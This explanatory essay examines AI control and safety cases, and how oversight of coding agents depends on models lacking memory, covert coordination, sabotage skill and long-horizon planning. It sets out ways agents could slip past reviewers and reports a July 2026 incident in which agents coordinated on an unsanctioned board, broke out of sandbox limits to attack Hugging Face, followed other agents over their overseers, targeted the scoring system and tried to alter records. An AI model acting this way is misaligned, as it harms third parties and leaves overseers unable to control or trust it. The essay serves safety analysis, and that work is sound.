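# AI control schemes that depend on the weaknesses of current models

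## What does it mean for AI oversight to depend on a model's weakness?

AI control is an approach to safety in which a developer uses a capable AI model without being sure it will behave well, and relies on monitoring and restrictions to prevent serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea, which is older than the name, to work in the early 2010s on "boxing" AI systems (sealing them off from the outside world) and monitoring their outputs.

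The case for these control schemes has always depended partly on models being unable to remember earlier sessions, secretly coordinate with other copies of themselves, sabotage a task undetected, or follow a plan for weeks. Developers have commercial reasons to remove some of these weaknesses, since a model that remembers and plans further ahead is a better product. A scheme can therefore become less safe even if its monitoring stays the same.

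### A coding agent and its reviewers

Suppose a company runs many copies of a coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits software on its own. Together, the copies propose 5,000 changes to the company's code every day. No staff could read them all, so a second model reviews every change and holds back any that look wrong, while engineers read a random sample of 100.

With these invented figures, a single harmful change has a 2% chance of being in the engineers' sample. If the agent made fifty harmful changes in a day, the engineers would have about a 64% chance of reading at least one, though they might not recognise it as harmful. The sample therefore helps somewhat when harm is spread over many changes, but catching a single decisive change depends almost entirely on the second model.

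The coding agent is an *untrusted model*, meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm and the company cannot show that it is well behaved, though it may be. A *monitor* is a person, program or second model that reviews what an untrusted model does or writes, so the reviewing model and the engineers are both monitors. The *control protocol* is a set of steps meant to prevent serious harm even if the agent tries to cause it. It consists of the monitors' work and restrictions such as a rule that no change goes live before review.

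These measures still need a *safety case*, which explains why they are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will run. It has four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the coding agent, the objective might be to keep the chance that it causes more than $10 million of damage in the next three months below one in a thousand. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims, which are supported by evidence, mostly test results. The scope specifies the model, tools and safeguards the safety case covers. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing.

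Very little of this is routine yet. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to build a safety case for a coding agent at a fictional robotics company whose robots share a workspace with people. They could not make the case for deployment as they had first framed it, so they widened the system to include more safeguards and replaced the decision to deploy with a lesser one, whether to invest in further controls and evidence. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

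### Four ways to argue that the agent is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four categories, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an *inability argument*, the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm even without safeguards, just as an infant who cannot walk could not steal the diamond. If this argument held for the coding agent, the company could dismiss every reviewer, give the agent access to every internal system and still suffer no serious harm.

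A *control argument* is the claim that a system is safe because the safeguards around it prevent it from causing harm. For example, a coding agent might well be able to wreck a company if left alone, but not if a reviewer has to approve its changes.

In a *trustworthiness argument*, the claim is that the coding agent could cause the harm but reliably will not, just as the robber has the skill and opportunity to steal but does not. The evidence is how the agent behaves in tests. That behavior has to carry over to real use, where the agent may meet rare inputs that no tester tried or notice an opportunity that no test offered.

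Finally, in a *deference argument*, a credible AI adviser judges that the coding agent is safe, and the company accepts the judgement because the adviser is at least as reliable as its own experts. The company then needs a trustworthiness argument for the adviser.

### Why a jail still needs a weak prisoner

On the face of it a control argument leaves the model's weaknesses behind and rests on the safeguards. Its structure shows otherwise. Clymer and colleagues set out the inability argument as a series of steps:

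1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a system which fails them could not carry out the listed strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, a round of extra training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
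5. The system will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period that the safety case covers.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the system and its users are.

A control argument also assumes that outsiders cannot steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and that the safeguards impose some set of restrictions. It then follows the same steps, except that the red team looks for ways to evade the safeguards and the developer has to show that the system cannot carry them out. In the running example, "the agent cannot wreck the company" becomes "the agent cannot wreck the company with changes that the reviewer would pass". The second claim is much narrower, but it is still about what the agent cannot do.

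The control argument also depends on that claim more than one might expect, because it makes a cautious assumption. Clymer and colleagues have the developer assume that the untrusted model is pursuing its best available strategy to cause a catastrophe. The argument therefore can't rely on the model having good intentions, only on the safeguards being strong enough for the model's level of ability. Any gain in ability then reduces safety unless the safeguards improve too. If the developer assumes that the reviewing model is reliable, Clymer and colleagues require a separate trustworthiness argument to support that assumption.

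Developers can blur the line between inability and control. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, could not lead to severe harm in the company's internal deployments. The company presented it as an inability case, but Barrett and colleagues observe that it assumed the company's own oversight would be in place, which arguably makes it a control case. The difference matters to customers because they buy the model without that oversight.

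Relying so heavily on inability is open to a fair objection. Barrett and colleagues listed the doubts about their fictional safety case and found that many would be fatal to an inability argument alone but were less serious once the case relied mainly on safeguards. One of these doubts was about *evaluation awareness*: a model that recognizes it is being tested could hide what it can do. They rated this a severe problem for the inability part of the case and inapplicable to the control part.

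The general point holds, since a company that can shut its robots down quickly has less to fear from a misjudged test. But the rating looks too generous. The template in Clymer and colleagues requires that fine-tuning bring out hidden ability, and it keeps this requirement for control arguments. One of the doubts about control that Barrett and colleagues left open is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, which is also a doubt about ability. Safeguards reduce how weak a model must be for a safety case to hold, but the case still depends on some weakness.

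### The order in which developers fall back on the arguments

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, then on trustworthiness and eventually on deference as AI systems grow more powerful. Inability arguments stop working early because usefulness and danger draw on the same abilities. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably also do some of the dangerous things on a red team's list. Control arguments work for longer, but they fail when the model can evade even the best practical safeguards, or when the developer can no longer show that its red team thinks of everything the model might. They think trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems would probably require fundamental advances in research, so developers cannot simply skip ahead to them.

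Buhl and colleagues also predicted that early safety cases would rely on models' inability to cause harm and that later ones could not. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues could still describe the systems of the time as utterly incapable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting. By August 2026 Barrett and colleagues thought that inability arguments would probably no longer be viable for the most capable systems. They cited the stealth that OpenAI's agents had shown in July while attacking the AI company Hugging Face.

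According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its developers intend), it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. Alignment matters more as the model gains broader access. So the progression from control towards trustworthiness also occurs over the life of a single model, which Clymer and colleagues did not describe.

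Particular weaknesses matter most in the control phase. An infant robber is so far from being able to steal the diamond that nobody needs to list the skills it lacks, and an honest robber's skill doesn't matter. Whether a jail holds a robber depends on details, such as whether that particular prisoner can pick that particular lock.

### Four weaknesses and what they spare the monitor

Four such details recur in arguments for control, and each takes some work off the reviewing model in the running example.

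- *Persistent memory* is information that a model keeps and can use after a session ends; without it, the agent cannot learn over many sessions which kinds of change get through, so the reviewer can judge each session by itself.
- *Covert coordination* is joint action by several model instances that their monitors do not recognise as joint action; if the copies are incapable of it, the reviewer need not search 5,000 changes for pieces that are harmless alone and harmful together.
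- *Subtle sabotage* is deliberate harm to a task that a reviewer would take for an honest error or for sound work; while the agent is bad at it, the reviewer can look for changes that seem wrong and need not treat every ordinary bug as a possible attack.
- A long plan is one that exceeds the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate; an agent with a short horizon has to attempt any harm within a stretch of work that the reviewer can take in as a whole.

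Readable reasoning text, known as a *chain of thought*, also helps the monitor, but this help comes from the model's behavior rather than from an inability.

The four are not independent. Barrett and colleagues left open the serious possibility that tools, memory and accumulated context would make a model capable of stealth it had lacked when tested alone. A notebook can also help an agent continue a plan it would otherwise have lost track of. When several safeguards rely on the same condition, losing that condition can defeat them all at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. The estimated risk may then rise by far more than the loss of any single safeguard would suggest.

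### Skill limits, design limits and imposed restrictions

"The model cannot do it" covers three different situations, and they end in different ways.

A *skill limit* exists because a model is not good enough at something. Training removes it, usually without anyone intending to. OpenAI encountered a similar case in July 2026 with a model built for long tasks. According to the company's statement in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* (2026), earlier models that ran into the restrictions of their sandbox "would simply stop and return to the user", whereas the new one "often kept trying". It is hard to say whether the earlier models were unable to continue or just not inclined to, but their stopping was equally convenient for their overseers in either case.

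OpenAI paused the deployment. It then added a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user, and replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. When oversight relies on a model lacking a skill, the warning that the model has gained it is a change in test results or, as here, in behaviour during use. That warning can come late, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might delay it further.

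A *design limit* follows from how the model is built. For instance, the coding agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so no session changes the model itself, however skilled it is. A new architecture could remove this limit. Clymer and colleagues consider systems that keep training during use and might learn, from hundreds of conversations with experts, steps they did not know when the developer tested them.

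Here the warning comes early, because engineers must design and build the new architecture before anyone can deploy it, but it helps only if somebody is thinking about safety at that stage. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the moment of deployment, whereas aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development. They want managers to weigh the risks of a novel architecture before building it, such as one that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot read.

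An *imposed restriction* exists because the developer withholds a tool, a communication channel or stored information. For example, the company might give its agent nowhere to keep notes, or give copies of the agent no way to message each other. The restriction ends when someone decides to lift it, perhaps a product manager who has never seen the safety case, and this can happen in an afternoon. Tests of the model alone won't detect the change, because the model is the same as before. But the decision is made by a particular person at a particular time, so it gives a clear warning if the people responsible for the safety case hear about it.

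Developers can record how oversight depends on a model's weakness. Buhl and colleagues want the scope of a safety case to state which changes to the system or its setting require an updated case. Barrett and colleagues have their fictional company assess the agent with its surrounding software and permissions, rather than the model alone. After an update, such as a move from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, the company must revalidate the agent before it can merge code again.

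Most of the four weaknesses mix these kinds, which affects how long they last. The agent lacks persistent memory because its weights are fixed and the company gives it no notebook, so changing either would end the weakness. Covert coordination is harder to acquire because the copies need both a channel and the skill to use it unnoticed. But the copies in the example all write to the same body of code, which is a possible channel that a developer cannot easily withhold. Subtle sabotage depends almost entirely on skill, as does long planning, except where the company also cuts sessions short.

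## Do AI models still lack lasting memory?

The coding agent forgets because its weights are fixed and it has nowhere to save notes. By late 2026, many commercial agents could save notes, and several research groups were developing models whose weights change during use.

### Where a model can hold information

A model's *weights* store what it learned in training. They persist between sessions, but in most current products sessions don't change them, so they carry nothing from one session to the next. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes most AI systems as static after deployment. The developer controls the weights unless it has published them, in which case anyone who has a copy can change it.

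The *context window* is the text that a model can take into account at once, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has opened. The *harness*, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools, assembles this text. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session of its coding agent, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context window. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation may disappear even before a session ends, when the harness condenses a long session to make room.

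*Notes and files* carry information from one session to the next if the agent can reopen them. Claude Code writes notes about the user's preferences, corrections it has received and the state of the project. The notes stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them, even after the harness has deleted the old transcripts. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them.

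*Product memory* is a feature of the service around the model. In the usual arrangement, as *PersistBench* (2026) describes it, the service extracts short statements about the user from past chats and inserts them as text before the user's next question. This lengthens the prompt but does not change the model.

| Where the information sits | Does it survive the session? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|
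| Weights | Yes, but the session adds nothing to them | The developer, or anyone holding a copy of published weights |
| Context window | No | The user and whoever runs the harness |
| Notes and files | Yes, until someone deletes them | Whoever grants the agent storage, and the agent that writes there |
| Product memory | Yes | The company that runs the service, with settings for the user |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of learning on the job, describes learning as an update U: (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e). Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything stored outside them and e for new experience, while θ′ and s′ are the updated values. With frozen weights, θ′ equals θ and only s changes, so a model can still form lasting memories, but only outside its weights.

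### What forgetting spares the reviewer

When the coding agent starts every session with no memory of earlier ones, it loses any half-finished harmful plan when a session ends. It also loses any useful discovery, such as a password in a log file, and any lesson from a rejected change.

A hypothetical example shows how much those lost lessons can matter. Suppose there are twenty kinds of harmful change and the reviewer has a blind spot for one of them. A session without memory has to guess which one, so an attempt at harm has a 95% chance of raising an alarm. An agent with a good record of past reviews might find the blind spot before it attempts anything. The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but a safety case that assumed it would stop 95% of attempts would be badly wrong about the second agent.

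Even without lasting memory, agents have always carried some information from one session to the next, because they read the code, comments and task records left from earlier sessions. *Continual Learning Exam* imitates this with simulated office software that keeps an agent's records from one assignment for the next.

### What the products remember

Consumer assistants acquired memory first. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began to save facts in April 2024, mostly when a user asked it to. In April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" began to draw on past chats without any request. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported on 4 June 2026 that a rebuilt version was going out to paying users in the United States and would soon reach free accounts. OpenAI attributes the wider release to a roughly fivefold cut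 in the computing power needed to serve free users.

Most of the information carried between these chats is about holidays, diets and cameras, and would be little use for sabotage. Memory in working agents matters more for control. Claude Code writes its own notes by default in sessions on a user's machine. Anthropic also sells Managed Agents, a service that other companies build agents on. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes file stores that several agents can share, with separate read and write permissions.

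In May 2026 Anthropic went further and launched a feature, also named "dreaming", that reviews an agent's recent work and picks out what to keep, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says this scheduled process reviews many sessions together and finds "patterns that a single agent can't see on its own", including recurring mistakes and ways of working that agents converge on. It is a research preview, and developers have to request access. For anyone who uses it, the assumption that one session cannot build on what another found is false.

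Customer demand for memory is strong. Anthropic reports that the retailer Rakuten cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97% with memory, and that completion rates at Harvey, a legal AI company, rose about sixfold with dreaming. The figures come from the customers, and Anthropic reports them without explaining how they were measured, so they are weak evidence of how well the memory works, though better evidence that customers want it.

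### How well agents use what they keep

Many memory benchmarks test whether a model can answer questions about a long record of conversations. *When Does Memory Help* (2026) lists several, including LongMemEval, with histories of about 115,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and BEAM, with histories of up to 10 million. It argues that these tests check only answers, whereas an agent must act on what it remembers. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) reports that agents with high scores on existing benchmarks often fail to adapt over the long term or to reuse skills in open-ended settings.

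*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to the coding agent's situation. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in the same job. In one task, an engineer maintains an old chip design. The agent lists which published fixes affect the chip, then uses that list to diagnose a fault, adapt a fix, obtain security approval and write a notice for customers. The model's weights stay frozen, but the agent keeps its memories and skills from one task to the next. An agent that fails an assignment cannot go on to the later ones in that task.

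Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the best of 17 combinations of model and harness, passed 42.17% of the assignments with one try at each. With feedback and a second try, it passed 47.67% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median combination, also with a second try, got past the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and past the fifth in only 8.33%.

That drop may not be due to forgetting. An agent that passed every assignment at a constant rate of 62.5% would finish all five about 9.5% of the time, close to the observed figure. The marking is also strict, since the agent must meet every criterion to pass an assignment, and assignments average about 27 criteria. An agent with perfect memory that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 44% of assignments. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that measuring the contribution of memory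 would require a matching run in which the harness is reset before each task. Without one, its scores cannot support a claim that agents remember badly.

Six models ran with the same weights in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With a second try, they passed an average of 28.17% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.75% in OpenClaw. The harnesses differ in more than memory, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from memory. The gap still matters for control, because a developer who finds that an agent is weak in one harness has not shown that it will be weak in another.

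### Weights that change during use

*Continual learning* is learning that persists throughout a model's working life. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), its distinguishing feature is persistence, which means that information from use has to go back into the system and influence later behavior. One method is *test-time training*, which adjusts some of the model's weights while it is in use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to add this to existing language models by updating only a subset of their weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counted 87 papers on weight updates during deployment and called the field fast-growing.

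Much of this work doesn't yet give models memory of earlier sessions. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) distinguishes a model that adapts while it reads one long text from a model that has learned something it can use later. To tell them apart, researchers can remove the original text and test whether the model still recalls its content, can apply it to rephrased questions and has kept its other knowledge. The paper finds that several of the lines of research it examines lack this evidence.

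Google Research has gone further towards lasting change with a method it calls "sleep", described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While awake, the model stores new information in fast, short-term components. During sleep, it takes no input, moves that information into new parameters reserved for it, and trains on examples it generates itself. In one test, the model learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages, and its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell. The method is research rather than a product, and people still set the training rules.

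*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu et al., November 2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without a training run, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. The model had access to its weights, its graded answers and a way to run itself.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports finding no independent replication and notes that the accuracy gains come from mathematics problems and a single model family. The preprint's abstract describes accuracy that "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions, but the article notes that each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Five of the eight sessions ended with the model withdrawing its edit.

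If even a modest version of this result holds, a model can usefully edit weights once it has access to them, so weights stay fixed partly because nobody has given it that access. The Rio Times also describes an MIT experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited 0.016% of a much smaller model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A company whose coding agent works on machine-learning systems might give the agent this access without thinking of it as memory.

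Developers have a reason to leave released weights alone. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of changing them is "loss of certification", because the test results and red-team reviews that customers rely on all refer to one particular set of weights. Notes leave the weights unchanged, but those results may no longer apply, because an agent with a year of notes may behave quite differently from the same agent tested with an empty notebook.

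*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) concludes that a model can handle some changes in its surroundings with external aids, such as notes, but must learn others in its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) suggests that further training can improve how agents use the experience they have kept. A developer could therefore make an agent's notes more useful by training the agent further, without changing how the notes are stored.

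### Can overseers simply read the notes?

Stored notes are, however, easier to supervise than a human employee's memory. Claude Code's notes are plain text that a user can read, edit or delete. Managed Agents keeps a log of which agent and session each memory came from and lets developers restore an earlier version. Developers who use dreaming can review its changes before they take effect. A safety case could reasonably cite these advantages.

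But they help only if somebody looks at them. Dreaming can also update memory automatically, and Claude Code's notes are stored on an individual user's machine rather than with a safety team. ChatGPT's users review a summary of what the service has synthesized. The engineers in the running example can read only a small sample of the agent's changes, so they would not keep up with notes from all those sessions either. A second model could read the notes, but then the company has to trust that model too.

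Many of the most useful notes would also look innocent. Claude Code, for example, keeps a category for corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed. A conscientious agent needs that record, but an agent trying to learn what its reviewers reject would need it too, so an overseer cannot tell from the note which kind of agent wrote it.

Inspecting a model's memory would lose most of its value if the memory were no longer stored as text. *RPMem* (2026) stores what a model learns across sessions in parameters instead of notes. On PERMA, a benchmark of memory across sessions, this raised five models' scores by between 5.95 and 20.41 percentage points compared with giving each model either no history or its full history as text, whichever scored higher. If results like these hold up in products, developers will have a performance reason to choose memory that overseers can't read.

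### Is unreliable memory still a protection?

A second reply is that agents use their memories too poorly for any of this to matter yet. This is partly right, because a plan that depends on recalling many details correctly across many sessions can fail at many points. But a control argument needs an upper limit on what an agent could do when it is trying to cause harm, and benchmarks mostly measure average performance on other work. The model also needs no skill at recall to use a single helpful line in Claude Code's index, because the harness shows it that line every time.

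The evidence also goes out of date quickly. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether agents drop outdated memories, which is worth measuring, but it ran its six memory systems on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A poor result would therefore be weak evidence about the agents that companies were using two years later.

### When forgetting makes an agent less safe

Forgetting has counted as a protection so far, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that it can also weaken alignment. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that its long-running model stayed aligned for longer when trained to remember them better. OpenAI gives no measurements, but the mechanism is easy to see. If a user tells an agent at the start to leave the customer database alone, the restriction works only while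 the agent remembers it.

This is forgetting within a session, whereas the protection described earlier comes from forgetting between sessions. A developer can, at least in part, reduce the first kind and keep the second. Claude Code separates instructions written by people from the model's own notes, and it rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after condensing a long session. A company could keep those instructions and switch off the model's notes. The agent would then repeat mistakes that someone had already corrected, unless a person wrote the corrections down.

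A model with better memory may still not follow its instructions. Anthropic warns that the model treats both kinds of text as context and may not follow them strictly, so it advises users to enforce essential rules through the harness. Memory can also mislead a model, and *PersistBench* tests whether stored facts leak into unrelated subjects or make a model too eager to agree with its user.

### What remains of the limit

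The remaining design limit is narrow: in most products, using a model does not change its weights. Methods that would change them are still being researched. A safety case can rely on this limit for a particular agent if the agent also has no means of editing its own weights. Fixed weights do not mean that the agent will forget, because notes and product memory can store information outside the weights.

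Agents now fail to remember past sessions mostly because people restrict their memory, and those restrictions are often weak. In Claude Code, a single setting turns the model's notes on or off. It is on by default for local sessions and, with one exception, off by default in environments that a customer hosts itself, so the same model may remember past sessions on an engineer's laptop and forget them on the company's servers. A company that wants its coding agent to forget has to check every place the agent runs, and the agent will still find its earlier work in the code.

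## Can copies of a model coordinate without being noticed?

Every copy of the coding agent can read the work that other copies leave in the company's code. Two copies can usually exchange information anywhere that one session can store something for a later one. A control scheme that reviews each copy's work separately relies on the copies not using such places to act together.

Covert coordination involves three abilities that are easy to confuse. Copies can cooperate over an open channel, such as messages that anyone could read. They can also match their actions without communicating, if each does what it expects the others to do. The third ability is hiding either kind of cooperation from a monitor that is looking for it. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that models could cooperate over open channels and some evidence that they could match their actions without communicating. The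 evidence about hiding was much weaker.

### What overseers gain when copies act independently

The reviewing model judges each of the coding agent's 5,000 daily changes separately. Suppose the company's software makes the same safety check in two places, and two copies of the agent each remove a different one because the other makes it redundant. Each change looks like tidying up, but together they leave the software without the check. Independent copies might occasionally do this by accident, but copies working together could do it whenever they chose. To catch them, the reviewer would have to compare changes with each other, and 5,000 changes form about 12.5 million pairs.

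When copies act independently, the company also gets early warnings. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1% chance of attempting something harmful on a given day. If they act independently, there will be about ten attempts a day, and almost certainly at least one on the first day. Even a mediocre reviewer would soon expose the problem. If the copies instead have a 1% chance of acting as a group, nothing happens on about 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 1,000 make an attempt at once. The average number of attempts is the same in both cases, but in the second the company has no small failures to learn from.

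A company may have one copy of an agent review another copy's changes because the agent is the most capable reviewer it has. But the reviewer isn't independent of the copy that wrote the change, because both have the same weights. They probably have the same blind spots, and they share any hidden aim that the model acquired in training. If the reviewer is willing to let harmful changes through, the two copies only need a shared understanding of which ones. Long before language models existed, game theorists studied whether players could reach such an understanding without exchanging a message.

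### Matching without a message

Suppose two people who cannot communicate each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. Random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. People do better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*, options that each person expects the other to choose because they stand out.

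Copies of a model have an advantage over different models in this game. If a model answers 50 in 60% of its runs (an invented figure), two copies will both answer 50 about 36% of the time, even if neither knows that the other exists. If a model chooses option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, two copies choosing independently match with probability Σ*pᵢ*², which is never lower than the rate for random guessing. Two different models can easily do worse than random guessing, because one may favor 50 and the other 100. A copy that is trying to match can also use its own likely choice to predict its partner's fairly well.

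Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one question, the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In the "coordinate" version, players earned points only if they chose the same option as an unseen partner. In the "pick" version, they earned the points whatever anyone else chose. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

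| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models (Meta) | Qwen models (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |

The models matched almost as often when they had no reason to as when they were trying, while people with no reason to match rarely did. Much of the models' matching therefore seems to come from similar habits, so teaching them not to cooperate might not remove it.

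The models matched less often when the researchers pooled different families, and on the Nottingham questions people coordinated clearly better than that mixed group. Each model column in the table combines several versions from one family, so it doesn't show how often identical copies match. But mixing versions that favor different answers can only lower the match rate, so on average each version must match copies of itself at least as often as the family's pooled score implies.

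Aharon and colleagues found that more reasoning did not help models coordinate, though they had expected it to, as it does for people. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order between runs. Copies of the coding agent that work on different parts of the software would have a similar problem, since what comes first for one may not come first for another.

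Increasing the model's size helped more than reasoning did. In a bargaining game, two players decided separately who should get each of several disks, and both lost points on any disk they disagreed about. With plain instructions, the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-oss was better at avoiding these disagreements than the 20-billion-parameter version. Its human partners earned an average of 32.0, compared with 18.8 for the smaller model's partners, while both models earned about 28.5 themselves.

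A harmful plan would probably require copies to match on more than one choice. Two copies might, for example, have to match on five separate choices, each with five options. A score of 2.50 means they match half the time on each choice, so they would match on all five only about 3% of the time.

A shared hint can change this calculation. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When the instructions recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They scored 4.96 in the "pick" version, equivalent to matching about 99% of the time. At that rate, the two copies would complete the five-choice plan 96% of the time. Oddly, they scored only 2.86 with the same hint when told to coordinate. The hint also made little difference across all the Nottingham questions, so a hint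 evidently has to suit the choice. But copies of a coding agent receive the same instructions and read much of the same code, so they have many possible hints in common.

The experiment involved harmless choices and had no monitor, so it measured how well copies matched their choices but not whether they could conceal this. Its main analysis used open models from 2024 and 2025, with fewer results for stronger commercial models. It supports the modest conclusion that a safety case shouldn't assume copies will behave independently just because they cannot exchange messages.

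### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests provided evidence about open cooperation between much stronger models. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many communicated with each other, and a large group attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the attack, as did investigators from two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research.

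TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to outside investigators, about 1,200 agents posted about 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, an average of nearly 60 each. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) puts the number of agents that found the board at 1,196, out of tens of thousands running in that period.

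The agents began cooperating well before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, during a training run. In early July, OpenAI repaired an outage that the agents had caused and, as a side effect, cleared their message board. The agents had a new one by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face over the following days. On 20 July, about ten weeks after the first message, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

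The agents apparently aimed to do well on the test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board during the incident came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. Their focus was now the system that would score them. According to OpenAI, many believed that this system would also check how they had reached their answers. The version in use did not check this, so the extra work gained them nothing.

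Besides exchanging tips, the agents divided up the work, offered one another expertise and sometimes waited when another agent asked them to. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent whose chain of thought included the line "We should obey collective". The agent tried to delay, but was apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail individually.

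In another case, an agent recognized that a step was unauthorized and paused, but continued after a second agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists this tendency to adopt goals from other agents among the causes of the incident. The tendency complicates safety cases, because tests on one copy at a time measure how often a lone copy misbehaves, and a group may behave worse than those tests suggest if its reluctant members follow the others.

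Groups can also contain members that resist. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part, and one proposal to email a dataset's owner drew a firm objection on the board. Others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. About 500 of the 1,200 agents that communicated did not join the attack. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' character, but it would be more useful to an overseer if agents that refused also reported what they had seen.

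The incident also shows that communication and memory are closely linked. Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* reports that the messages seem to have begun when a model lacked a file it needed and tried to ask other models whether they had it. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often started when agents noticed a note that another agent had left as external memory. Once they shared a board, agents could continue work that others had begun. Agents may therefore acquire a collective memory even if their developer gives them none.

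### Were the agents hiding or just unwatched?

The Center for AI Safety describes the agents as communicating "unnoticed by humans" and calls their cooperation covert in its title. This fairly describes how it looked from outside. Agents can keep their coordination unnoticed by disguising it, but they need no skill at concealment if nobody is looking.

In this case, OpenAI watched the agents very little. It had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it says they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Leech and Fraser point out that the activity took place on OpenAI's own infrastructure, in English or something close to it. OpenAI's later replay of the incident with monitoring on also suggests that the agents had not disguised their activity well. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July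 did not know that the board existed or understand how much the agents were communicating.

Leech and Fraser nevertheless have grounds for describing the agents as "highly invested in tampering with evidence". Both reports found that agents had tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. Hindustan Times adds that one in five of the agents the outside investigators examined had expressed clear interest in manipulating evidence.

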